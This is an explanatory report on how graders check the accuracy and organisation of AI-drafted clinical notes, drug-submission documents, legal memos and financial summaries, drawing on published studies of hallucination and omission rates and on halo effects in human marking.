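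Graders can at least check most carefully where AI scribes tend to fail. According to *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, the most frequent omissions were psychosocial context, normal findings and patient-reported symptoms. Normal findings can matter clinically, even though they are easy to dismiss as padding. In the worked example, "no fever" is part of the evidence that the infection has not reached the kidneys.

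### Grading severity

Asgari and colleagues class an error as major if it could change the diagnosis or treatment. This rule is quick to apply, but it puts a delayed blood test in the same class as a fatal overdose. They therefore assessed the major errors again with a method adapted from medical-device safety, which combines the likelihood of an error with the worst harm it could do. This second scale also has a level called "major", but there it covers the death of one patient.

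In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had three emergency physicians grade AI notes for 50 patients. The physicians gave separate safety scores for incompleteness, hallucination and faulty logic, among other problems, on a scale adapted from a World Health Organization classification, from 1 (life-threatening) to 5 (no risk). They scored no hallucination below 4, but gave a 2 for incompleteness in 13 of the 150 ratings and for faulty logic in 11. The model is old, but the separate scores are worth copying, because checking only for invented facts would have made these notes seem nearly harmless.

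Few studies of medical summaries analyse the risk to patients. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, cites a review of 30 in which only one did. The review's lead author has since helped to develop a method for this, described in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026). It adapts a technique that engineers use to rank the ways a system can fail.

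### Sentence rates and document rates

The study by Asgari and colleagues is one of the largest to check AI-written notes by hand, and people often quote its main figures without their units. The team ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, mostly varying the instructions given to GPT-4. They recruited 50 doctors, who had to pass a test on the procedure before starting and earned £5 per note. The doctors checked each note against its transcript, using software that highlighted the closest matching sentences in the other document.

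| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with the error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Graded major | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Graded minor | 107 (56%) | 1,426 (83.3%) |
| Average per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |

The two percentages have different denominators. The omission rate of 3.45% is calculated over the whole transcript, including greetings, repetition and small talk that no note should include. The share of relevant facts that the notes left out must therefore have been higher, but the study does not report it.

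Everyone who wrote the paper worked for Tortus AI, and the first set of instructions they tested came from the company's own product. The senior clinicians who settled disagreements were also company staff. This is a conflict of interest, although the team did publish some bad results. When they had GPT-4 extract a list of facts before writing the note, the 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, 25 of them major. An earlier set of instructions had produced nine hallucinations, four of them major, in the same number of notes.

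That one failed experiment accounts for more than a quarter of all the hallucinations in the study. Another experiment used notes written by clinicians. The 1.47% is therefore an average over good, bad and human-written notes, not the error rate of any single system. The two best sets of instructions did much better. One led to one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes, and the other led to two major hallucinations and no major omissions. These results probably make the instructions look somewhat better than they are, because the team refined them by comparing them on the same consultations.

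It is easy to read 1.47% as meaning that fewer than two notes in a hundred contain a hallucination. But the average note had 29 sentences, and any of them could be wrong. If each sentence has probability *p* of containing a hallucination, and errors occur independently, the probability that a note of *n* sentences contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* = 0.0147 and *n* = 29, 35% of notes would contain at least one hallucination. For notes of 60 sentences, the share is 59%. Counting only major hallucinations, about 17% of the 29-sentence notes would contain one. The true shares in this study were probably a little lower, because errors cluster. The 54 hallucinations from the failed experiment, for example, were in at most 25 notes. But the calculation includes only the errors that the doctors noticed.

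Comparing rates without checking their units can mislead, as a pilot at Stanford shows. Eleven physicians received AI-drafted discharge summaries for their own patients and gave feedback on 100 of them. Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries* reports hallucinations in 2% of summaries, inaccuracies in 20% and omissions in 25%. The 2% is a share of documents, so it should be compared with about 35%, not with Asgari and colleagues' 1.47%, which would make the Stanford result look slightly worse.

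Even that comparison is unfair to the older study. The Stanford tool used a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*. The Stanford physicians recorded inaccuracies separately, some of which Asgari and colleagues would have called hallucinations. They were also giving feedback during their working day, without a second reader checking every sentence. Most of the summaries received low harm ratings, which fits Stanford University's (2026) description of them as safe, but the 2% is much weaker evidence that hallucinations were rare.

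*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reports that published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest figure, from Asgari and colleagues, is a share of sentences, so some of the spread may come from mixing units such as sentences and documents. Differing definitions add to the spread. *Beyond human ears*, a commentary on AI scribes, notes that some researchers count only factual inaccuracies as hallucinations, while others include omissions and inconsistencies. The audit of three commercial scribes that found a failure in 31.3% of notes used a rate per document and counted omissions as failures.

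### Apparent errors that are not errors

Graders mark some correct claims as wrong, often because the writer inferred them from the source. If a patient says that she gave up cigarettes in 2010, the writer can accurately call her an ex-smoker, because her words leave no other possibility. If she says only that she takes metformin, the writer cannot conclude that she has diabetes, since doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome. A workable rule is to accept inferences that must be true given the source and reject those that are only likely.

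Explanations that seem likely can be wrong. According to an AI summary in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication because control was getting worse. The reason in the record was that the patient had tolerated the lower dose. The blood test that would have shown worsening control had not yet been done. Asgari and colleagues put invented causes like this one in a separate category, which made up 10% of the hallucinations they found.

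Charting conventions can also look like errors. Doctors write "denies chest pain" for a patient who said no when asked about it, and they expand or shorten the names of drugs. But a stock phrase is still a claim, and "no known allergies" is an invention if nobody asked about allergies.

A writer may know things that the source doesn't contain. A doctor can see that a patient is pale and write it down without saying it aloud, but a scribe that had only the audio would have to invent the same sentence. Chung and colleagues met this problem with their human-written summaries. The writers had talked to the patients and read notes that were missing from the research database, so many of their statements had no support in the records that graders could search. Such a comparison can make doctors look less accurate than a model simply because the doctors knew more.

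Redaction causes a similar problem. Reviewers in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* recorded 15 hallucinations in which the model had filled in words blacked out in the original note. The model had no basis for those words, but notes in a working hospital would not have these gaps, so the errors are weak evidence of how often it would invent things there.

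The source may be wrong. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes and found that none consistently produced error-free transcripts. Four often repeated or dropped words. If the dropped word is "no", a grader who has only the transcript will mark a correct note as wrong, or approve a wrong one. Graders should check any disputed claim against the recording, and they need a "cannot tell" label for inaudible passages so that they don't have to guess. Medical records have errors too, and Chung and colleagues note that these can remain in old documents after someone has corrected them in newer ones.

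A study of heart-surgery summaries shows how much a faulty reference can distort the grades. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 cardiac surgeons to rate AI summaries of the same 10 hospital stays, with the physician's own summary alongside for comparison. Correctness averaged 3.56 out of 5, but 17 of the 150 ratings were 1s and 18 were 2s. Most of these low scores, 14 of the 1s and 12 of the 2s, came from cases where the surgeons thought the AI had got the postoperative day (the number of days since the operation) wrong.

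The researchers then checked the days against the dates of admission, surgery and discharge in the hospital's data. They found wrong days in four of the 10 physician summaries and none in the AI summaries. The surgeons had seen that the two documents disagreed and had assumed the physician was right. If those 26 ratings had been 4s, the average would have been 4.0.

Gao and colleagues attribute some of the other low ratings to simplified wording, such as "amiodarone" for "IV amio and lopressor". Writing "amio" out in full is harmless, but Lopressor is a different drug, so unless the summary mentioned it elsewhere, the surgeons had found a real omission.

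The sample of 10 summaries, four of them faulty, may also have had an unusually high share of errors by chance. When the researchers used a language model to screen all 4,538 physician summaries in their collection, it flagged possible errors in the postoperative day in only 6.35%, though it probably missed some. The AI's perfect record on dates is less impressive because it wrote its summaries from the same timeline that the researchers used to check them.

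## Checking drug-submission, legal and financial documents

Graders of drug-submission, legal and financial documents check claims against a source, as graders of clinical notes do, but they look in different places and need different knowledge. A clinical note usually reports one consultation, so its grader has one recording or one patient's record to search. A drug company's trial report depends on many tables of data, and a legal memo depends on law that a later court may have overruled.

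### Drug submissions

Medical writers draft a clinical study report mainly from the trial's protocol and its results. The company writes the protocol before the trial to set out how researchers plan to run it. Statisticians produce the results from the trial data as tables, listings and figures. The report's structure comes from ICH E3, a 1995 guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common standards for drug regulators and companies. E3 covers what a report must contain and how to arrange it, but Viswanathan (2026) points out in *Measuring Quality in the Age of AI* that it doesn't cover how to measure the quality of the writing.

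A drafting tool can get this structure right by filling in a template, so correct structure is very weak evidence of correct content. Suppose a table of side effects shows nausea in 12 of 150 patients on the drug (8%) and 6 of 150 on placebo (4%). Under the correct E3 heading, the draft reads "Nausea occurred at similar rates in the two groups (12% and 6%)". Anyone who finds the right row can see that the model reported patient counts as percentages. Judging whether "similar" is fair is harder and requires some statistics, because the rate on the drug was twice as high, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

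Viji Queen V, Alisha and colleagues used their company's AI tool to summarise 38 published clinical studies, then scored each of the 180 resulting sentences out of 7. They presented the study, *A Sentence-Level Assessment Framework for Evaluating AI-Generated Study Summaries*, at ISPOR Europe, a health-economics conference, in November 2026. Interpretation was one of the most common sources of serious error.

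| Quality | Average score | Maximum | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.96 | 2 | 98% |
| Accuracy | 1.69 | 2 | 85% |
| Completeness | 1.47 | 2 | 74% |
| Order of information | 1.00 | 1 | 100% |
| Total | 6.12 | 7 | 87% |

Critical inaccuracies appeared in 7.2% of the sentences (13) and critical omissions in 8.9% (16), even though the total looks good. The summaries averaged fewer than five sentences each, so as many as a third of the summaries could contain a critical inaccuracy. Every sentence got the point for order, so that criterion didn't distinguish good sentences from bad ones.

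The team checked the sentences against experts' summaries of the same studies, not against trial tables. The summaries came from clinical overviews, the documents in which a company discusses its clinical evidence for a regulator, and they can be wrong or incomplete. All the authors work for MadeAi, which makes the tool. A company has little reason to exaggerate its product's critical errors, so the 7.2% is more likely to be too low than too high.

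A total score can hide a serious error even when accuracy gets extra weight. Viswanathan, who works for the software company Peer AI, proposes a Quality Index in which accuracy and compliance with guidance count for 25% each, clarity and completeness for 15% each, and consistency and efficiency for 10% each. In the article's example, an AI draft states that a product remained stable for 24 months, although the study ran for only 23. The draft scores 50 out of 100 for accuracy and 82.25 overall. Even with zero for accuracy, it would have scored 69.75 overall. It scores 96 for efficiency because the correction changes only one character. Readers who check the separate scores can still see the low one for accuracy.

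Sometimes the graders cannot get the source documents. AI Verify Foundation's *Clinical Study Report Authoring* describes how Resaro, an independent testing firm, tested a report-drafting tool belonging to the drug company MSD (known as Merck in the United States and Canada). Resaro examined one report on one publicly available trial. Its staff had no direct access to the original protocol and tables, so they reconstructed the source material from the generated report.

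This method can detect a paragraph that contradicts a table in the same report, but it can't show whether the table is right. It also can't detect a result that the tool left out of the report, because that result would be missing from the reconstructed source too. A language model made the first comparison, and people reviewed only the passages it flagged. They found its judgements generally reliable, but their review could not reveal errors that the model missed. The case study gives no error rate, so it is more useful as a warning about checking reports without the original data than as evidence about the drafting tool.

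Protocols need a different check because they describe a trial that nobody has run yet. *From RAGs to riches* (Markey, El-Mansouri and colleagues, 2025) compared drafts with regulators' guidance. GPT-4, which is now long out of date, wrote 140 protocol sections covering 14 diseases. The drafts scored over 99% for medical terminology and over 80% for relevance, but just over 40% for clinical thinking and logic, which measured how closely they followed the guidance. The researchers also planned to score references, but GPT-4 supplied none.

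One draft for a tuberculosis trial excluded patients with HIV, diabetes, liver disease or kidney disease. The guidance asks companies to include patients with HIV, and the other three groups if feasible. A reader who did not know this could easily mistake the exclusions for sensible caution.

The team then tried retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model. The score for clinical thinking roughly doubled, and the references were correct and appropriate nearly 80% of the time. These percentages are only a rough guide, because GPT-4 did much of the scoring itself and the authors work for Boston Consulting Group, which advises drug companies.

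### Checking legal citations

A grader has to check that each authority cited in a legal document exists, supports the claim and is still good law. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) audited research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant providers in the United States, and found failures of all three kinds.

| Check | Failure in the audit |
|---|---|
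| Does the authority exist? | Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. |
| Does it support the claim? | Westlaw's tool stated that, under *Robers v. United States*, a lender who receives the collateral has got back part of the loan money. The Supreme Court had held the opposite. |
| Is it still good law? | Lexis+ AI relied on *Arturo D.*, a California decision about searching cars, and cited *People v. Lopez* in support. *Lopez* had overturned it. |

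A grader can usually check whether a cited authority exists by looking it up in a legal database. To check whether it supports the claim, the grader has to read the opinion carefully, because judges often set out an argument before rejecting it. In one answer, Westlaw's tool stated that a federal appeals court had recognised a statute as unconstitutional, when a defendant had argued this and the court had disagreed.

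Checking that the cited case is still good law may not be enough either. One Lexis+ AI answer about abortion linked to a real case that no court had overturned, but it relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The grader therefore also has to check that the legal rule itself still applies.

Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to each tool and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. For example, a correct statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage counts as a hallucination if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of questions and Westlaw's tool on about 33%. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against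 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to include something false.

The grading was strict about false statements but lenient about omissions, because an answer that only partly addressed the question could still count as correct. A memo needs a stricter rule on omissions, since a missing exception can reverse its advice. But the written instructions worked well for the errors they covered. A fourth grader, who had not discussed the task with the first three, regraded 48 answers using only the instructions and agreed with the earlier grades on 85.4% of them.

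LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the audit, from spring 2024, appears to cover older versions of the products. Its percentages are a poor basis for choosing a tool now, but the same kinds of error still occur. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026), a study of Indian law, found that chatbots struggled with changes to statutes. Meta AI often applied the rules from before an amendment, with an average stated confidence of 9.1 out of 10. Its rate of high-confidence errors was 31.7%, against 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT, so even confident answers need checking.

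Large law firms also make these mistakes. The News' *Lawyering is thinking* (2026) reports that a partner at Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for a motion with fabricated citations and misquoted statutes. Checking only that each statute existed would not have caught the misquotations.

### Grading the rest of a legal document

A memo can cite current law accurately and still be poorly reasoned. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. They averaged 72% for factual correctness but under 40% for legal reasoning. One of them, GPT-4.1, was over 97% accurate at picking out details such as dates and parties. The examiners worried that the models' "deceptive fluency" could persuade inexperienced lawyers to accept flawed arguments.

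In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested how AI tools affected the quality of law students' work. They gave 127 students six realistic assignments, including a memo, a client email and a non-disclosure agreement. Each student did two without AI, two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves sources. The trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (AEA RCT Registry, 2024), specified that law professors would grade accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism from 1 to 7, and that the average of the five grades would be the overall quality score.

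Both tools raised overall quality on four of the six assignments, by about 10% to 28% for o1-preview and 8% to 15% for Vincent AI. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports that the gains were mainly in clarity, organisation and professionalism. Students using o1-preview also produced better analysis on three assignments. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, though o1-preview improved it when students analysed a single document they had been given.

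Three of the five grades measure form, so the average, like a PDQI-9 total, can rise even if accuracy falls. The researchers counted hallucinations separately and found 11 in the work done with o1-preview and three in that done with Vincent AI. According to an earlier version of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, students using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as students working without AI. A firm that looked only at overall quality would have chosen o1-preview despite its higher hallucination count.

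These counts are small for about 250 assignments per tool, and both tools are old. The trial also graded work that students did with AI help, not unedited AI drafts. Even so, the trial is good evidence that a tool can improve the organisation of legal work without reliably improving its accuracy. An earlier blind-graded trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that GPT-4 improved students' legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

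Experts sometimes grade a document against the law without checking whether its facts are true. For *AIReg-Bench* (2026), Marino, Hunter and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems. Each excerpt went to three of six legally trained raters, who scored from 1 to 5 how likely the system was to comply with a particular article of the EU AI Act. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

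Two of the six experts had strong biases in opposite directions, and without their ratings alpha would have been 0.786. The team kept these ratings because removing raters after seeing the results can make agreement look higher than it was. Some disagreements were large. For one credit-scoring system, two experts gave the top score for compliance and the third gave the lowest.

These ratings measure only the compliance that the documents describe. The systems did not exist, so the experts could not check the descriptions against them. A real company could get a 5 for describing excellent safeguards it had never built, and a grader would have to inspect the system to find out.

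*SteuerLLM* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed method, adopted from tax examiners. It splits the reference answers to 115 German university exam questions into statements, each worth a set number of points. The grader looks for each statement in the AI's answer and gives full or partial credit. This is a good way to find omissions, but the total is the sum of the points earned, so a false statement that matches none of the expected ones does not necessarily lower it.

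A language model did most of the grading. As a check, three people with a background in tax law independently graded 20 statements. All three agreed on only three of them, and their intraclass correlation was 0.367. Wind and colleagues attribute this to the subjectivity of partial credit. They may be right, since the clinicians in the VeriFact study, who chose a label for each claim instead of awarding points, agreed much more often. Twenty statements are too few to be sure, but splitting a document into small pieces does not guarantee agreement.

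### Financial reports and government summaries

To check a financial figure, a grader often has to recalculate it as well as look it up in the accounts. If a draft states that revenue rose by 12%, the grader has to find the revenue for both years, confirm that the company calculated them on the same basis, and recalculate the increase.

Mohsin (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP*, tested five language models on analysing narrative text rather than figures. The models answered ten questions about the business description in each annual report, using three years of reports from seven large US technology companies, including Apple and Tesla. Five experts rated each of the 1,050 answers from 1 to 5 for relevance, completeness, clarity, conciseness and factual accuracy.

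Mohsin reports that the experts agreed more on relevance and factual accuracy than on clarity and completeness, but agreement was close to chance on all four. Averaged across the five models, alpha was about 0.08 for relevance, 0.04 for factual accuracy, and 0.02 for both clarity and completeness. The study is therefore weak evidence that financial experts can agree on accuracy when they rate whole answers.

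The questions may explain part of this. One asked which business strategy suited the company best, and another asked the model to rate how clearly the company explained its business. The annual report contains no single right answer to either. The scores also differed little, with overall averages between 3.92 and 4.08, and a narrow spread tends to lower alpha.

With so little agreement, the ranking of the models is unreliable. Mohsin also mistakenly names Claude as the most factually accurate model, with an average of 4.10, although the experts' scores in the same paper give Gemini an average of 4.21.

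Graders can agree more easily on whether a summary contains specific things the reader asked for. In early 2024, Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, had Amazon test whether an AI model, Meta's Llama 2, could summarise five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* quotes a press account of the trial. Ten ASIC staff did the same task, and reviewers graded both sets of summaries without knowing that AI was involved. The criteria included coherence, length, recommendations and references to ASIC and to regulation.

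The human summaries scored 81% and the AI summaries 47%. Staff were especially far ahead of the model in finding references to ASIC, which a grader can check by searching the submission. The model did best on coherence and consistency, scoring 10 out of 15 according to iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work*. But some of its summaries missed the submission's central point or included analysis that the submission did not contain. Three of the five reviewers said they had guessed they were reading AI-written text, so the blinding only partly worked.

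The trial is now mainly of historical interest. Llama 2 was already out of date when the results became public, and five submissions would be too few to measure a current system. The design is still useful because separate scores for references and recommendations show a developer what to fix.

### What it takes to check one claim

The table compares a single claim from each kind of document. The examples are invented.

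| Document | Claim | What the grader has to open | What the grader has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical note | "Increase ramipril to 10 mg" | The recording | Whether the doctor gave that dose |
| Trial report | "Nausea occurred at similar rates" | The right row of the safety table | Whether the numbers match and the wording is fair |
| Legal memo | "The court allowed the search" | The opinion, then later cases and statutes | Whether the court held this and whether the rule still applies |
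| Compliance document | "The system records every decision" | The regulation and the system itself | Whether this meets the legal requirement and whether it is true |
| Financial report | "Revenue rose by 12%" | The accounts for both years | Whether the figures are comparable and the calculation is right |
| Summary of a submission | "The firm recommends tighter regulation" | The whole submission | Whether the firm recommends this and whether it is a main point |

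Legal and compliance checks can go out of date when the law changes, even if the document and the facts stay the same. A memo that was right in March can be wrong in June because a court has overruled a case it relies on, and an amended regulation can make a compliance document out of date. Graders should therefore record when they checked the law, and someone should check it again before anyone reuses an old document.

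## Grading organisation without letting it colour the accuracy score

Organisation needs a score of its own, because an error count does not cover it. Graders can break it down into five aspects.

| Aspect | Question for the grader | A fault in a visit note |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Can the reader follow the sequence of events? | The follow-up scan comes before the fall that led to it |
| Headings | Does each heading describe what is under it? | "Medication" sits above a paragraph mostly about diet |
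| Repetition | Does the note repeat facts for no reason? | The plan gives the same blood test twice |
| Flow | Does each sentence follow from the one before? | "It" refers to a drug named two paragraphs earlier |
| Placement | Is each statement where the reader will look for it? | The date of the next blood test is in the middle of the history |

### Text in the wrong place

Placement is the hardest of these to grade, and users complain about it. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) reviewed a year of feedback on the AI scribe made by their employer, Suki. About one in ten of the 480 users who left an unfavourable comment complained about misplaced text.

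The team also tested whether language models could find misplaced sentences. Three clinicians divided up 40 notes from ACI-bench, a public set of medical conversations with expert-written notes, and marked the sentences they thought were in the wrong section. Not counting moves from one part of the patient's history to another, they marked 46 sentences in 16 notes. Four LLM judges read the same notes, each looking for one kind of misplacement, such as a plan in the history or a test result in the physical examination. The judges found only 13% of the sentences the clinicians had marked, or about six. The clinicians had marked only 24% of the sentences the judges flagged.

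Most of the mismatch comes from a difference in convention. For 32 of the 46 sentences, the clinicians complained that "plan belongs in assessment". The assessment is what the doctor thinks is wrong, and the plan is what to do about it. Many notes put both under one heading, and the judges treated them as one section, so none of the four checked for this fault. Another clinician might also have marked different sentences. Only one clinician labelled each sentence in the main round, and Gupta and colleagues report no agreement figure for misplacement.

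The judges did much better with faults that the researchers planted. They found 27 of 28 plan sentences moved into the history, and all 40 symptom reports inserted into the examination. When the researchers asked the broad question of whether "Content is in the wrong section of the note", the same model found every planted sentence but also flagged 28 of the 40 unaltered notes. Half of its 64 flags on those notes were for content that the researchers' rules allowed in the history, such as family background or symptoms the patient did not have.

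A human grader given an equally vague instruction would probably judge by the layout they learnt in training. Evaluators can avoid this by giving graders the hospital's template and a list of what may go in each section. Gupta and colleagues similarly separate defects from preferences, and do not count a plan in the history as misplaced if the doctor likes it there. They also count repetition only within a section, because reviewers were inconsistent about the same fact appearing in two sections.

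### When placement changes the meaning

Some misplaced text is a content error, because the heading is part of the claim. Suppose a patient says on the telephone that her left ankle is swollen. The line "Left ankle swollen" is true under "History", but under "Examination" the next doctor would take it to mean that a clinician saw the swelling, which nobody did. The same error can occur in a legal memo that puts the losing side's argument under "Holding".

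To decide which score a misplaced line should affect, a grader can read the heading and the line together as one sentence and check it against the source. "On examination, the left ankle was swollen" is false, so the error belongs in the accuracy score. "The plan is to repeat bloods in two weeks" is still true if the line appears in the history, so misplacing it affects only the organisation score.

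The grader should then look at the section where the text belongs. Gupta and colleagues point out that if the fact is there too, the misplaced copy is a repetition, and if not, that section has an omission. For example, a doctor who checks only the allergy section before prescribing will miss a penicillin allergy that appears only in the fourth line of the history. If the allergy section reads "None known", the note also contradicts itself.

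Layout can also make a true statement ambiguous. In the trial described in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026), staff often wanted to change the layout, conciseness and tone of AI notes. They reported that these sometimes affected the clinical meaning, for example by leaving it unclear who was responsible for part of a patient's care.

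### When the two scores move apart

In the same trial, at a hospital service on Australia's Gold Coast, AI notes scored higher than doctors' notes on organisation but slightly lower on accuracy. Before the launch, the AI scribe ran silently in five outpatient clinics while doctors wrote their notes as usual. A senior clinician then compared 18 pairs of notes, using eight items from the PDQI-9 and a transcript of each appointment.

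| Item | Doctor's note | AI note | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised | 3.89 | 4.67 | +0.78 |
| Thorough | 3.94 | 4.56 | +0.61 |
| Succinct | 4.17 | 4.61 | +0.44 |
| Useful | 4.33 | 4.61 | +0.28 |
| Comprehensible | 4.33 | 4.56 | +0.22 |
| Synthesised | 4.28 | 4.50 | +0.22 |
| Internally consistent | 4.78 | 4.89 | +0.11 |
| Accurate | 4.83 | 4.67 | −0.17 |
| Total out of 40 | 34.56 | 37.06 | +2.50 |

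(Some differences look slightly off because of rounding.)

The doctors did better only on accuracy, and that difference hardly affected the total. The gain in organisation alone was more than four times the loss in accuracy.

Eighteen pairs are too few to show that the AI notes were less accurate. The difference of 0.17 amounts to three points across all 18 notes, which a single bad note could account for. The organisation gap is 14 points, which is harder to attribute to one or two notes. But the only grader belonged to the project team, and Memon and colleagues describe no blinding. The transcript also came from the scribe, so it may have contained the same errors as the AI notes.

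Other evaluations have found much larger gaps between form and content. In *Streamlining Ophthalmic Documentation With Anonymized, Fine-Tuned Language Models*, four physicians rated AI-written case summaries. In 118 of 186 ratings they completely agreed that the summary was formally correct, but in only 43 did they completely agree that it was medically correct. *A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting* reports that drafts of pre-anaesthesia assessments averaged 4.23 out of 5 for fluency, 3.86 for coherence and 3.29 for consistency. Consistency in this kind of evaluation usually means agreement with the source. The same tool's emergency discharge summaries had no such gap, scoring 4.55, 4.60 and 4.78 on the same three measures.

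These results show that professionals can give a well-written document a poor mark for content, but the mark might have been even lower if the document had been badly written.

### Why a well-written document may seem more accurate

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily people take in information. People are more likely to judge a statement true if it is easy to read, familiar or often repeated. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, argue that this affects people who grade language models, because the models write so fluently. They describe it as a case of the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the scores for separate qualities.

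Their paper draws on earlier psychology research and does not test graders itself, but it does show how many medical evaluations could be affected. Nine of the 19 papers the team sampled from leading medical journals used rating scales to measure factual correctness and completeness. *Expert Evaluation of the Perceived Accuracy, Relevance, and Safety*, a study of AI-written information for older patients, describes its results as a measure of perceived accuracy because experts may give fluent text a good score despite subtle errors.

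### Early experiments on tone, grammar and length

Two experiments from 2023 tested whether style affects judgements of accuracy. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, telling them to sound authoritative in some answers and uncertain in others. Online crowd workers then marked errors in the answers without seeing these instructions. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

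| Tone | Answers with a factual error, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers had the most factual errors, and the crowd workers reported the fewest in them. Measured against the researchers' error rates, the workers reported more than half of the errors in the uncertain answers but less than a tenth of those in the authoritative ones. These fractions are unreliable because the researchers knew what they were testing, and each of their percentages probably comes from about 60 answers and a dozen or so errors. The 300 answers covered five styles, including two that varied the complexity of the language.

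A second test in the same paper is closer to a pure halo effect. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer that the model had written for a different request. The workers rightly marked it as irrelevant but were also more likely to mark it as factually wrong, even though they were told to judge facts regardless of the request.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, deliberately included errors in the answers they tested. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length, the facts and the quality of the English, and edited the results by hand. They then paired every version with every other in both orders, making 5,280 comparisons. A group of 377 crowd workers chose the better answer in each pair or called it a tie. Twenty "experts", who had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not necessarily specialists in the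 subjects, judged 200 of the same pairs. The table gives Elo ratings for four of the 12 versions.

| Version | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |

The crowd workers rated long answers with major errors 55 Elo points above short, correct ones. At that gap, they would be expected to prefer the long, false answer about 58% of the time, compared with only about 31% for the experts. Some of the major errors were obvious, such as the advice in one answer about stress to drink ten cups of coffee a day.

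Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language. This did little for the crowd workers, who gave short answers almost the same accuracy rating whether the answers were correct (963) or had major errors (955). The experts distinguished correct answers from false ones much better, but they may have let content lower their language ratings. Long answers with major factual errors got 1010 for language, well below the 1109 for correct answers and close to the 992 for answers with bad grammar, although the false answers had no planted language errors. However, the researchers' definition of language included coherence, and absurd advice can reasonably seem less coherent.

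The language models in both experiments are long out of date, but this matters less than usual because the experiments tested human readers. A bigger problem is that the readers were not professionals checking a document against its source. The experiments also varied tone, length and grammar, not organisation.

### Evidence from teachers and clinicians

Vögelin, Jansen and colleagues (2020) tested how organisation affects essay marking in *Organisational quality of ESL argumentative essays*. They took two strong and two weak English essays by Swiss pupils and made two versions of each. One version had at least five paragraphs and 12 linking phrases, such as "in addition". The other was a single block of text with three simple connectives. Each of 53 trainee teachers marked four essays, two in each style.

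The better-organised versions got higher marks on every scale. The researchers measured each effect with eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1 and here gives the share of variation in marks explained by the change in organisation, after setting aside the other factors. It was high for organisation (0.85), as it should be, but it was also 0.40 for vocabulary, 0.24 for grammar and 0.20 for spelling. The vocabulary effect is partly legitimate, since the linking phrases are vocabulary. The spelling effect is harder to defend, because both versions had the same number of spelling mistakes.

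The procedure may have made the halo effect stronger. The trainees gave each essay an overall mark first, so they had already committed themselves to a general opinion when they gave the separate marks.

Later studies with real, unaltered texts have also found halo effects. Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues (2026), in *Pursuing fair writing assessment*, compared the marks of 200 trainee teachers with those of trained experts. Spelling and vocabulary affected the trainees' other marks most. Lohmann, Lötscher and colleagues (2025), in *Testing teacher judgments comprehensively*, analysed 6,300 judgements by 315 trainees and found that language quality affected marks for other qualities. But these biases were much smaller than the effect of the quality the trainees were supposed to be marking.

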